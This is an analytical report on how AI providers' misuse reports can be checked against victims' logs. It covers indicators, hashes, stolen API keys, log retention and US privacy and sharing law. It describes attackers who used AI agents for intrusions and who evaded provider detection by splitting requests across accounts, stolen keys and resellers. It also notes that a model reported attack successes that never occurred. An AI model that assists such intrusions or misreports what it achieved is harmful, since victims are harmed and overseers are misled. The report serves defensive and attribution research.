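Volexity also concluded that the hackers used language models to write phishing emails. This would be valuable corroboration if Volexity had worked it out from the emails before it heard from OpenAI, but the dates don't show whether it did. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and hacking groups, dates Volexity's report to 8 October 2025. OpenAI's report links to a Volexity page with 6 October in its address and a different title, so OpenAI had probably seen a draft. Companies often coordinate like this, and it helps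 them find matches, but it means the two reports are probably not entirely separate discoveries.

### The Korean-language accounts

OpenAI also banned a cluster of accounts whose users wrote in Korean and worked on malware. It says indicators from its investigation overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix, but does not list them.

Trellix's *The Coordinated Embassy Hunt* describes at least 19 phishing attacks on embassies and foreign ministries between March and July 2025, mostly on diplomatic missions in Seoul. The emails posed as invitations and diplomatic letters. Each led to a password-protected archive containing a shortcut disguised as a PDF. Opening the shortcut started a script that fetched further instructions from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The script also uploaded details of the victim's machine to GitHub and eventually loaded a version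 of XenoRAT, a program for controlling someone else's computer.

Trellix attributed the campaign to Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, but found that its working pattern looked partly Chinese. About 62% of the activity pointed to China's time zone (UTC+8) and 35.5% to Korea's (UTC+9). Work also stopped completely over China's Qingming holiday (4 to 6 April). Trellix had medium confidence that the operators were working from China or were culturally Chinese.

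The overlaps OpenAI describes are the Korean language, activity consistent with the same two time zones, and similar themes and topics. The accounts also experimented with retrieving files from GitHub and handling its access tokens, both of which the embassy malware did. OpenAI considered all this consistent with what the security industry knows about North Korean hackers, but said it could not make the attribution independently.

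That caution seems right, because each of these traits is common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten accounts out of a million belong to the embassy hackers, and that all ten write in Korean, are active at the right hours and ask about GitHub tokens. If one in a thousand of the other accounts also does all three, a search for the combination returns about 1,010 accounts, only ten of them the hackers', whereas a search for an email address would return one account.

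Some details don't fit well either. The phishing drafts that OpenAI saw were often about cryptocurrency and imitated government bodies or financial companies, whereas Trellix's victims received diplomatic invitations. Several accounts worked on software for Apple computers, while the embassy malware ran on Windows. One group can run several projects, but the two reports match less closely, item by item, than the word "overlap" suggests.

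OpenAI says it found no evidence that its models had generated the malicious programs in Trellix's report. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the hackers were adapting an existing program and had little need for ChatGPT to write one. The published evidence therefore shows only that some Korean-speaking malware developers with similar habits used ChatGPT. These developers may have been the embassy hackers.

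Trellix published more specific details that OpenAI could use to test this further. The hackers used the GitHub accounts blairity and landjhon. If either name appeared in a prompt, it would be nearly as strong a match as the email address. OpenAI could also check whether the OpenAI accounts, if they existed by then, were inactive from 4 to 6 April. The joint version of the Trellix report by Lanstein and Pham (2025) came out on 18 August, so these details were public well before October. The word "indicators" could cover almost anything, so OpenAI may have made both checks without publishing the results.

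OpenAI cites no incident-response report for its third hacking case, which involves a Russian-speaking malware developer. It says it saw the accounts' users post evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for criminals, but it does not name the channel. If it had, readers could have searched for the posts instead of relying only on OpenAI's statement.

### Indicators without totals

Anthropic's September 2026 report goes further than OpenAI's by including indicators for several cases. It covers seven areas of misuse, including hacking. Most of its case studies start with a summary, followed by findings, an account of how the customers used Claude, and the company's response. Any indicators usually come at the end.

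| Case | What Anthropic lists |
|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Malware names, indicators of compromise |
| GTG-50014, ShinyHunters affiliates | Places where stolen data went, Telegram group identifiers, egress addresses |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking thief who turned to AI companies | Egress addresses |
| GTG-50021, a fake reseller of access to Claude | Indicators of compromise |
| GTG-50029, a hacktivist who attacked European political parties | Egress addresses, domains and services |
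| GTG-30006, an Iranian malware developer | Traces on infected machines, Telegram command channels, network behaviour |
| GTG-15001, a network of deceptive dating apps | Domains, one egress address, app identifiers |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking developers of hacking tools | None |
| GTG-30004 and GTG-30005, Iranian malware and military reconnaissance | None |

Most of the cases on political influence campaigns also include lists, typically of websites and social media accounts. The cases on weapons, biology and the copying of Claude's abilities by rival AI companies do not.

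GTG-50020 is probably the easiest hacking case for outsiders to test. Anthropic says that the thief attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, using similar methods. Each of those companies can search its logs for the egress addresses without Anthropic's help. If several found the same address within the same four days, they would have good evidence of the campaign, but they would still need Anthropic to tell them that the attacker had used Claude.

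But an egress address in a misuse report may be the wrong one for this purpose. It could be the address the attacker used to reach Claude, and a heading such as "Attacker egress IPs" leaves this unclear. Anthropic is clearer in the dating-app case, where it describes 38[.]129[.]138[.]244 as a proxy that carried the operation's API traffic in April 2026. (An API is the connection through which programs use a service.) Another AI provider could usefully search for that address, because the operation also used other companies' models. Someone who had only chatted on one of the apps would have no particular reason to expect it in a log.

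In the dating-app case, Anthropic gave Apple and Google the identities under which the developers had published their apps, along with details of how the apps avoided the app stores' checks. Apple and Google can compare these with their own developer records, but the public can't.

In the surveillance cases, some lists headed "indicators" contain nothing a company could look for in a network log. For one Chinese operation against religious groups, Anthropic lists state priorities, categories of target, features of document templates and typical security jargon. These may help another AI provider recognise the same customer. For a commercial surveillance company, Anthropic lists hashtags that the company's software tracked, and warns that they "are not indicators of the actor". Anyone who copied them into a detection system would flag ordinary people discussing Iranian politics.

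Among the cases without indicators, GTG-10007 stands out most because Anthropic describes the people in it so closely. The operators probably lived in Changsha, two were undergraduates, and one had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a job at another. Sangfor could presumably identify the former intern, but the roughly fifty organisations the operators targeted have no indicators to search for. Biographical detail makes a case study convincing, but here it does little to help a reader check the intrusions.

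The report also doesn't give the total number of accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking in those months, or the number of cases from which it chose these. Some individual cases include figures, such as the 42 organisations that the hacktivist tracked and the 14 or more whose internal systems it entered. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel activity and that the cases are not typical, so readers can't use them to estimate how common AI-assisted intrusions are or whether they became more common over the period.

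OpenAI's October 2025 report gives a total of more than 40 networks since February 2024. The total covers influence campaigns and scams as well as hacking, and a "network" may be one person with a few accounts or a large organisation.

### The 832 banned accounts

The study that Guru and colleagues published in June 2026 reports many totals for 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers selected these from a larger set of banned accounts because they knew enough about each one's activity to classify it.

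From a summary of each account's activity, they extracted the attack techniques, matched each one to an ATT&CK entry and counted the results.

The count came to 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, with a median of 16 per account. About 84% of the accounts used the model for defence evasion, which means hiding from security software or disabling it, and 56% used it to collect data from a computer's own storage. While 67% developed malware, only 6.5% moved around inside a network. Four in five had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

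Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this increase.

The study's choice of accounts affects all these percentages. Accounts that left a detailed trail were more likely to be included and had probably used more techniques, so the median of 16 may be too high for banned accounts in general. It is even less informative about hackers Anthropic never noticed. The study doesn't give the number of accounts it left out, so readers can't estimate the size of the bias.

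No one can match the totals to a particular intrusion either. Suppose the invented freight company wants to know whether its attacker used one of the 832 accounts. The company has evidence that someone moved from its portal machine to its file server, and 54 accounts used Claude for that kind of step. But the researchers anonymised the data, so the company can't compare dates, targets or addresses. Its attacker may have used one of those 54 accounts, one of the other 778, a different model, or no model at all.

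Some of the accounts may have had no victim at all, because the study counts malware development whether or not anyone used the program.

The study also counts each of its 832 accounts as one actor, though accounts and actors often don't match one to one. In the September report, one producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, and Anthropic attributed 16 other accounts to two linked Iranian units. If hackers do the same, the 832 accounts could belong to far fewer people. A profile of the techniques an account used wouldn't identify the people behind it. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, used 30 techniques and got the maximum risk score, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many.

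The American telecoms company Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches. Verizon got the figures from Anthropic, so their appearance there does not corroborate them.

A better test would be for another AI provider to classify its own banned accounts in the same way. If it also found many malware developers and few people moving through networks, the general pattern would be more believable. OpenAI's October 2025 report can't serve as that test because its categories are too broad. For example, "LLM-Optimized Payload Crafting" could cover several of MITRE's techniques. OpenAI calls its set of categories the "LLM ATT&CK Framework", linking to a 2024 Microsoft post, and the name is easily confused with Anthropic's tool, the LLM ATT&CK Navigator.

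### Google's two sets of records

Google has an advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. It runs the Gemini models, so it has account telemetry. It also owns Mandiant, whose investigators work on attacked organisations' networks and collect victim-side telemetry. If Mandiant found a phishing address in a client's mail, someone at Google could in principle look for it among the addresses behind Gemini accounts. That would be the comparison behind OpenAI's email match, made within a single company. (Mandiant's duties to its clients may limit such searches.)

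It is hard to tell from Google's reports how often anyone does this. Google Cloud's review of attackers' use of AI lists several purposes, including exploit development, reconnaissance and automatic command execution, and says that Google disables malicious Gemini accounts. But this general statement does not link any account to an intrusion that Mandiant investigated. By itself, it is a provider-only item, like the similar statements by OpenAI and Anthropic.

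The UNC2814 report came closer to combining the two positions, because Google both supplied the spreadsheet service that the attackers abused and published the indicators from the investigation. But that wasn't an AI service, so the case doesn't show what Gemini's records would add.

To check whether a Google report joins the two kinds of record, a reader can look for a single intrusion with evidence from both. For example, the report might give the time a Gemini user asked for help with a script and state that Mandiant later found the same script on a client's server. Discussing Gemini misuse in one chapter and Mandiant's investigations in another doesn't join the records, even if the same hacking group appears in both, because the group could have been identified by techniques that many attackers share.

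Even if Google did match Gemini account logs to Mandiant's evidence, readers would have to trust Google for both. The match would still be stronger evidence than an account log alone, because Mandiant's evidence would come from the client's machines, and the client could object if Google got it wrong. If Google also published the script's hash, other companies could search for the file themselves, although they would still depend on Google for the link to Gemini.

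## Why AI usage logs hold few traces that a victim could recognise

Google could compare every Gemini log with every file that Mandiant collects and still find very few matches, even for intrusions in which the attackers used Gemini. An AI provider logs text, whereas a victim logs network traffic and the effects of programs. The attacker can also rewrite the text before using it, send it through other people's computers and accounts, or never use it.

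### Generated code and deployed code

The code that the model wrote, which the provider has, may not match the file that ran on the victim's machine, because an attacker may edit the code, merge it with code from elsewhere, compile it (translate it into instructions for the processor) or abandon it. The Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's October 2025 report asked ChatGPT for components, such as code that reads a browser's saved passwords, because the model refused openly malicious requests. OpenAI thinks the developer then assembled the components elsewhere, but it could not verify what happened outside its platform.

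Even a trivial edit to a file makes comparing hashes useless. A harmless example is a file that contains only the words "hello world". It is a working script in PHP, a programming language for websites, because PHP prints any text that the programmer has not marked as code. The table gives the start of the SHA-256 hash, a common type of file hash, for three versions of that file.

| Contents of the file | First 16 of the hash's 64 characters |
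|---|---|
| hello world | b94d27b9934d3e08 |
| hello world, followed by a line break | a948904f2f0f479b |
| Hello world | 64ec88ca00b268e5 |

The first two versions differ by one invisible character, which many text editors add automatically when someone saves a file. If a model wrote the first version and a user saved it in such an editor, the provider could search every malware database for the hash of the model's code and never find the user's file. Nor could the provider tell from the two hashes that the files are nearly identical, because the hashes are no more alike than those of unrelated files. The provider also has to decide what to hash, since a chat reply often has explanations around the code.

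Compiling changes a file far more than a line break does. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes another Russian-speaking developer, who used ChatGPT to improve Windows malware and distributed it with a fake version of Crosshair-X, a program that draws an aiming mark on the screen for video games. The developer also disguised the compiled code with Themida, a commercial product. Other researchers could study the finished malware because some samples turned up on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, but very little of it would resemble the source code in OpenAI's logs.

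A failed hash comparison is therefore hardly evidence against a provider's claim. A match would be strong evidence for it, and is most likely when an agent delivers the file itself. GTG-50029, the hacktivist in Anthropic's September 2026 report, hid a webshell (a small script that lets an attacker control a web server remotely) among a victim's font files. Anthropic says the hacktivist built it on the spot after finding a flaw that allowed the upload. If an agent uploaded the script unchanged, the text in Anthropic's log and the file on the victim's server would have the same hash.

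### Connection addresses

The address an attacker uses to reach the provider often differs from the egress address in the victim's log, as in the freight-company example.

A provider can still learn something about where a customer is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of accounts that asked for information about people in the United States and the locations of federal buildings. The users connected through VPNs, but they wrote in Simplified Chinese and mostly worked mainland Chinese business hours, so OpenAI concluded that they were probably in mainland China. These clues help describe the customer but do little for a victim, because a firewall doesn't record the language of an attacker's prompts.

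The two addresses may sometimes match and still point to the wrong party. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then used AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. The traffic came from the organisation's own addresses. If the agents also contacted their AI provider from those addresses, the provider and any later victims would have logged the same address, which would have led them to the first victim.

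Malware that queries a model directly is different, because the requests come from the victim's device. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) examines PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that sends Gemini a description of the infected phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Google's log would normally contain the phone's IP address and some of what its owner was looking at. Such malware is still rare compared with the ordinary use of models to write code.

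### Success that did not happen

A transcript can describe a success that never occurred, as Claude's did in the GTG-1002 campaign. This can happen without anyone lying. In the freight-company example, the model counted 11 of 14 stolen passwords as valid, but only three let the attacker in. Suppose the other eight were correct but had expired, so the file server rejected them. The login output would mark each of the eight as "expired", but the model might still count them as valid. The provider's log would then contain both the wrong total and the login output needed to correct it.

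Investigators should therefore prefer command output to the model's account of it, and a misuse report should state which one each figure comes from. GTG-50020, the thief who attacked AI companies, seems to have had the same problem with unreliable accounts. Anthropic describes a workflow in which the thief's agents retested each finding for working access before adding it to a report. A provider that has the output of the retest can also use it to check the finding.

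Command output can also mislead, because attackers practise on test systems. The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 tested its exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) on lab copies of security products. In one session, GTG-50029 built a lab and debugged an exploit for WordPress, a program that runs many websites. The exploit later worked on at least four victims' sites. The log of such a session might contain successful attacks on the lab and on a victim a few lines apart, with nearly identical output.

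Attackers' statements are another source of exaggeration. OpenAI banned accounts that were running a romance scam, very likely from Cambodia. The scammers' prompts suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI had no independent way to check those figures. Anthropic faced a similar problem when intruders at an energy company claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reported this as the intruders' claim, which seems right.

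AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) compares an attacker's plans with the results. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, found a server on which a Russian-speaking attacker had left attack plans, source code and victims' configurations publicly accessible. The attacker had broken into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect company networks, in over 55 countries. AI had written detailed plans with technically accurate commands, expected success rates and time estimates. But the attacker's notes recorded repeated failures beyond the easiest targets, because the victims had updated their software or closed the necessary ports. An AI provider that had only the planning conversations could easily have overestimated the damage.

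Logs can also make an operation look less successful than it was. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert influence campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. If the user hadn't come back, OpenAI's logs would have contained the refusal but no sign that the campaign had gone ahead.

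### Activity under someone else's name

An AI provider records each request under the customer who owns the API key, even if a thief sent it. Anthropic says stolen keys give criminals something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and a way to hide.

The hacktivist GTG-50029 ran a campaign for about a month entirely on stolen keys. Switching between keys spread the attack over several customers' records and mixed it with their ordinary traffic. Anthropic presumably had to separate the attacker's requests from the customers' by content, timing and origin.

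The ShinyHunters affiliates who used a victim's key for about three weeks compromised a French retail chain and probed an online identity platform. If the retail chain had asked Anthropic whose account the attackers used, Anthropic would have correctly named the key's owner, who was also a victim.

GTG-50020 tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its API keys, then used them to continue attacking the vendor and other targets. In the provider's log, the attacks on the vendor would appear to come from the vendor's own account. An authorised security test looks much the same, because companies often use their own accounts to probe their own systems.

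Resellers can also cause errors about which model an attacker used. GTG-50021 sold what it called discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also stole their Anthropic account credentials and sold them to other resellers. If an attacker bought access from this group, the attacker's laptop would have settings and perhaps transcripts that name Claude, but Anthropic would have no record of the conversations. Police who compared the laptop with Anthropic's records might wrongly suspect the company of hiding something.

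Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. The requests went through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, did the same with requests from selected users of coding tools. One of these users was working with data from a Russian government agency linked to the defence ministry, and the requests exposed working credentials for a government database.

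Anthropic does not present these users as intruders, but an intruder's prompts could take the same route. Anthropic would then have the content of an attack under a fake account in Singapore, while the attacker believed that Kimi had done the work. Anthropic is the only source for this finding and competes with both companies, but the figures are specific enough that Moonshot could check them against its own request logs.

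### One operation in several logs

Attackers also divide their work, sometimes to avoid detection and sometimes because different tools are good at different things. The ScopeCreep developer signed up with temporary email addresses and used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation about one small improvement to the malware. One conversation was about an encrypted web request that didn't work, a problem many legitimate programmers have. OpenAI connected the accounts, but someone who saw only one account's log would have had little reason to suspect malware.

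The FortiGate attacker used at least two AI providers, relying on one model for most development and planning and on another for help moving through a particular victim's network. Once, the attacker gave a model the complete internal layout of a victim's network, including addresses, machine names and working credentials, and asked how to reach more systems. If that request went to the second provider, that provider could have identified the victim but not the tools used in the attack. The tools' source code was with the first provider, which perhaps had no information identifying that victim. AWS could describe both roles only because the attacker's server was publicly accessible.

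Software that pools accounts makes the fragments harder to interpret. Google found a China-linked group using a relay program that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts for shared use. Each account may then contain the work of several people, whose activity may also be spread over several accounts at three companies.

Attackers leave no record with any AI company when they run their own copy of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. Google suspects that UNC6508, another China-linked group, ran such models inside cloud systems it had broken into, according to SiliconANGLE. The owner of those systems might still find the model's files or an unexpected bill for computing time. The Chinese law enforcement user's status reports also mentioned locally run models.

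A victim or its investigators may find good evidence of AI use that a given provider can't confirm. Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed a criminal group's exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration program. The exploit let an attacker who already had a password get past two-factor authentication. It was a tidy script full of tutorial-style explanations, and it included a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google had high confidence that a model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, but it did not think the model was Gemini and did not name a more likely one.

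Providers can sometimes connect their separate evidence by publishing it. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year to an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name A2Z, and credited Anthropic's detailed reporting for the connection. That case involved propaganda, which leaves public posts to compare. Two providers with evidence of different parts of an intrusion would need something equally specific to link them, such as the name of the same target.

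### Logs that expire

All of this depends on both logs still existing. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) reports that the intruders had been in the victim's network for several months before Microsoft's investigators arrived. After that long, a victim may have deleted its earliest logs. AI providers also delete conversations, under rules and contracts that differ between customers.

Suppose the freight company keeps its logs for 90 days and the AI provider keeps conversations for 60 (both figures are invented). If the company discovers the theft after 75 days, it still has its own records of the break-in, but the provider's are gone. They are also gone if the company discovers the theft after 45 days but needs another three weeks to work out what to ask for. The company must therefore discover the theft and work out its request within the shorter of the two periods. This makes the first steps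 of patient intruders, such as spies who stay for months, the hardest to match to the provider's records.

### What survives

Some items do pass from one record to the other more or less intact.

| Trace | How it gets into the provider's log | Where the victim could look | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the target or its machines | The attacker types it, or a command contains it | Its own list of machines | Many attackers research organisations they never attack |
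| Address of the attacker's server | Code or settings that the attacker pastes into a prompt | Firewall log | The attacker may change it before the attack |
| Distinctive string | A prompt or the model's reply | Files and emails | Editing or disguising the code may remove it |
| API key inside malware | Each request that the malware sends | The malware file | The key may be stolen |
| Tool result | The agent program returns it to the model | Sign-in and process logs | It may come from a lab |
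| Time | The provider's clock | Any log | Common events match by accident |

Machine names are usually better evidence than internal IP addresses. Most companies number their internal machines from the same few reserved ranges, so an address like 10.0.0.5 exists in many networks, including the practice labs that attackers build, while a list of a dozen machine names is close to unique. The network layout that the FortiGate attacker submitted included both names and addresses, and the victim could probably have recognised it immediately.

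The best strings for matching records are ones that nobody else would have reason to write. The made-up severity score in the criminals' exploit is a good candidate. If a provider's model wrote it, the provider could search its logs for that score next to the name of the affected program. Another candidate is the simple fixed key that the Chinese-speaking ChatGPT users whose accounts overlapped with UNK_DROPPITCH used to encrypt their malware's traffic. If that key appeared both in the code they showed ChatGPT and in malware that Proofpoint recovered, it would be much stronger evidence than the general similarity OpenAI reported. They also left implausible placeholder contact details in their email signatures, which a recipient's mail system would have stored word for word.

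API keys are especially useful because the provider issued them. Microsoft's investigators found an OpenAI key inside the SesameOp backdoor and shared their findings with OpenAI, which located and disabled the key and its account. For each infected machine, the backdoor also created a storage area in that account with the machine's name, so OpenAI may have had a list of the victim's computers. The commands were encrypted, and the backdoor deleted each one after collecting it. OpenAI couldn't have read them alone, but Microsoft had the malware, which contained the decryption key, so together the two companies could have read any command that OpenAI still had a copy of.

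Researchers can also search for keys without starting from a known intrusion. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a year-long search of VirusTotal that found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were accidental leaks in files that weren't malicious, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. A key in a file is therefore a reason to look more closely, and only the provider can say whose it was. SentinelOne's researchers also found previously unknown malware by searching for prompts inside programs.

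A matching time is stronger evidence when the event is rare. Suppose the provider's log has a 20-second gap between a tool call to try a password and the result, and the freight company logged a failed sign-in during that gap. A night from midnight to six has 21,600 seconds, so an unrelated sign-in at a random moment would have a 1 in 1,080 chance of falling in the gap. With 100 unrelated sign-ins that night, the chance that at least one falls in the gap is about 9%. The company might log thousands of port scans, so at least one would almost certainly fall in the gap by coincidence. Two rare events that both match would be strong evidence, with odds of more than a million to one against coincidence if the events were independent of each other.

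The two clocks may also differ. If the victim's clock is three minutes slow, every event appears three minutes early, but the gaps between events stay the same, so an investigator can compare those.

### Why agents leave more than chats

An attacker who asks a chatbot for a script to test a list of passwords against a freight company need not mention the company, its address or any of the passwords. The provider gets a general question and the time it was asked. The attacker has to specify the target only when running the script, which may be a week later, and the output goes to the attacker's screen.

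An agent has to put the address in the command or look it up in a file that the agent probably wrote. The output of each command also goes back to the provider. In the freight-company example, 200 tool calls would leave 200 timestamped commands, usually with their output, whereas eight chat messages might have left nothing that the company could recognise.

During a long campaign, attackers can send the AI provider the same information many times. GTG-10007 saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions in files so that each new session could continue where the last one stopped. When an agent loads one of these files, its contents go to the provider again, so a recent session may contain the names of organisations that the group attacked months earlier, even if the provider has deleted the original conversations.

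This probably explains part of the difference between the companies' reports. In most of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the model ran or coordinated the attack, and Anthropic could count targets and describe break-ins hour by hour. OpenAI says its models ran none of the Russian-speaking developer's tools. OpenAI had mostly the developer's questions about code, so it could say little about victims, however willing it was to publish.

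An AI provider doesn't see everything that an agent's programs do. An agent can start a program that copies files for five hours and prints only "done" when it finishes. The provider then has the program's name, its start and finish times, and that one word of output. Only the victim's network logs could show how much data left the network.

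## What privacy, confidentiality and investigations keep out of reports

An agent's session can give the provider the target's name, the stolen passwords and the address of the attacker's server, but the provider may publish none of them. Privacy and confidentiality are too broad as explanations, because a reader needs to know whether the provider was unable to publish a particular item or decided not to.

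A provider can't publish a prompt it has deleted, and a statute or court order may forbid it to publish others. A contract can restrict publication almost as firmly, although AI companies write most of their own contracts and can change them. Any other omission is the provider's choice, including leaving out a victim's name, which is easy to defend.

The reason for leaving out an item also has to apply to that item. Privacy justifies leaving out the 14 user names and passwords from the freight-company case, but not the number of accounts that a provider banned.

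### What the providers keep and what their terms allow

AI companies revise their retention periods often. These are the main ones that three companies stated in late 2025.

| Company | Consumer chats | Requests through the programming interface | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Five years if the user allowed training on them, otherwise 30 days | Up to 30 days | By agreement with business customers |
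| OpenAI | Until the user deleted them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | By approval, for business customers |
| Google | 18 months by default; up to three years if a human reviewer had seen them | 55 days | By arrangement on its cloud platform |

Anthropic made an exception for misuse. When it flagged a conversation for breaking its rules, it could keep the conversation for up to two years and the scores from its automatic classifiers for up to seven. Deletion is therefore a good explanation for a provider's silence when a victim asks months later about an account that nobody had flagged, but a poor one when the provider caught the account in time.

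Under zero retention, the provider processes a request without storing its text. Anthropic still kept the results of its safety classifiers for such customers. If a thief used one of their keys, the company might know that a classifier had flagged a request but be unable to report the command that triggered it, because it no longer had the text.

Courts can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, according to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026). OpenAI objected that this would mean keeping billions of conversations, including ones users expected to disappear. The duty to keep new chats ended that September.

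The companies' privacy policies leave them a lot of room to disclose what an abuser did. Google's general policy has long let it share personal information to "detect, prevent, or otherwise address fraud, security, or technical issues". OpenAI's 2025 policy listed "industry peers" among the possible recipients of personal data and let the company share it after deciding that a user had broken its terms. Anthropic's policy allowed disclosure to protect people's safety, guard against fraud or enforce legal rights. None of these clauses requires the company to publish anything, but an intruder who signed up under them would have little basis for claiming that disclosure broke the policy.

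Business customers usually have a separate contract that treats their prompts as confidential. This matters most when a thief is using an honest company's account.

### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the American law most likely to stop a provider from publishing prompts. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, explain that the Act generally bars communications and computing services from disclosing the content of users' communications. It is less strict about information that identifies the subscriber, such as a name or credit card number, and about all remaining records, which most people call metadata.

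Congress wrote the Act for email and rented computers, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers conversations with an AI model. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that it does. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. Courts have also counted search queries as content, and a prompt is much like a search query.

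Pfefferkorn also points to a warrant application in which a Homeland Security agent cited the Act to obtain a ChatGPT user's data from OpenAI. Pfefferkorn concedes that this is weaker evidence, because the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants.

Most lawyers who have written about the question lean the same way. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarises a panel at a 2026 privacy conference, which agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots but warned that its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise. As of mid-2026, Colorado Lawyer found no reported decision that squarely settles the matter.

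A California murder case could unsettle it further. The defendant wanted the dead man's messages from Snap and Meta, but the companies said the Act forbade them to hand over content. In July 2024 an appeal court held that the Act did not protect the messages, because the companies could also use their customers' content for their own business purposes. Pell and Salgado think this is badly wrong. They write that no other court had held anything like it, and that scanning for malware or illegal images is part of running a modern service. Salgado directed law enforcement and information security at Google for 13 years, so this is partly a provider insider's view. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case in September 2024. Two years later it had not scheduled oral argument, according to At the Lectern's *The court's docket still has some old undecided cases* (2026).

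The appeal court's reasoning would apply at least as strongly to AI companies, because they scan prompts for misuse and some train models on consumer chats. If these practices take a provider outside the Act, scanning for misuse also helps free it to publish what it finds about intruders.

### What the Act would keep out of a report

Suppose the Act does cover AI providers. Its effect on indicators is then nearly the reverse of what a victim would want.

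If the freight-company attacker had pasted the server's address, 198.51.100.200, into the chat instead of leaving a blank, it would be part of a prompt and therefore content, which the Act protects most strictly. The relay address from which the attacker reached the provider, 192.0.2.10, is an ordinary customer record, which the Act lets a provider give to anyone except a government body. Governments can also read a public report, so there is some doubt about whether the provider may publish such records. Even so, the provider would have more freedom to publish the relay address than the server address, although only the server address appears in the victim's firewall log.

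Three of the Act's exceptions for disclosing content could matter here. A provider may disclose content with the user's consent, and it could argue that the user consented by accepting its privacy policy. It may also volunteer content to the police if it came across the material inadvertently and a crime seems to be involved, but material a company finds by searching its logs for hackers isn't found inadvertently. Finally, it may disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. That exception fits banning a customer who broke the rules, but disclosing a list of server addresses mostly protects other people.

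These exceptions allow disclosure but do not require it. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes an amendment to make that clearer. When an exception applies, withholding the information is the provider's choice.

The Act also can't explain why a report would describe prompts at length but leave out the indicators in them. Its definition of contents includes any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A paraphrase of a prompt gives its meaning, so the Act restricts the paraphrase as much as it restricts a server address in the prompt. A provider that publishes the paraphrase has presumably found a legal basis for disclosing content, so it would need a reason other than the Act to omit the address.

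In its case study of the Russian-speaking malware developer, for example, OpenAI paraphrased the requests, which included help with command-and-control servers, reverse proxies and VPN settings. It also noted that the operator used proxies and short-lived hosting, so OpenAI probably had some addresses. It published none, but it gave "relevant indicators" to industry partners. The Act bans disclosing content to any "person or entity", which includes a partner company.

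### The 2015 law on sharing indicators

OpenAI might answer that another law protects private sharing better than publication. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to share cyber threat indicators with each other and with the federal government for cybersecurity purposes, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That wording should override the Stored Communications Act for anything that counts as an indicator. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the 2015 law also protects companies from lawsuits over such sharing, including antitrust claims.

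The law defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify a threat, with examples that include malicious command and control and ways of exploiting a security flaw. The address of the attacker's server easily fits this definition, and the password-collecting script probably does too, but most of the rest of a transcript doesn't.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must check it for personal information and remove anything it knows identifies a specific person, unless that information is directly related to the threat. It can do this manually or with software. The company can share the address of a mailbox that sent phishing emails, and the address of the bookkeeper's hijacked router, because it carried the attack. It must remove the bookkeeper's name and the 14 employees' names and passwords.

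The law is less useful to a company that wants to post a list on its website. It covers sharing with other entities, which in theory includes everyone who reads the page, but a cautious lawyer would prefer known recipients.

The law was in force in early December 2026. It had expired at the end of September 2025, but Congress revived it through a series of short-term funding bills. The latest extension lasts until 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

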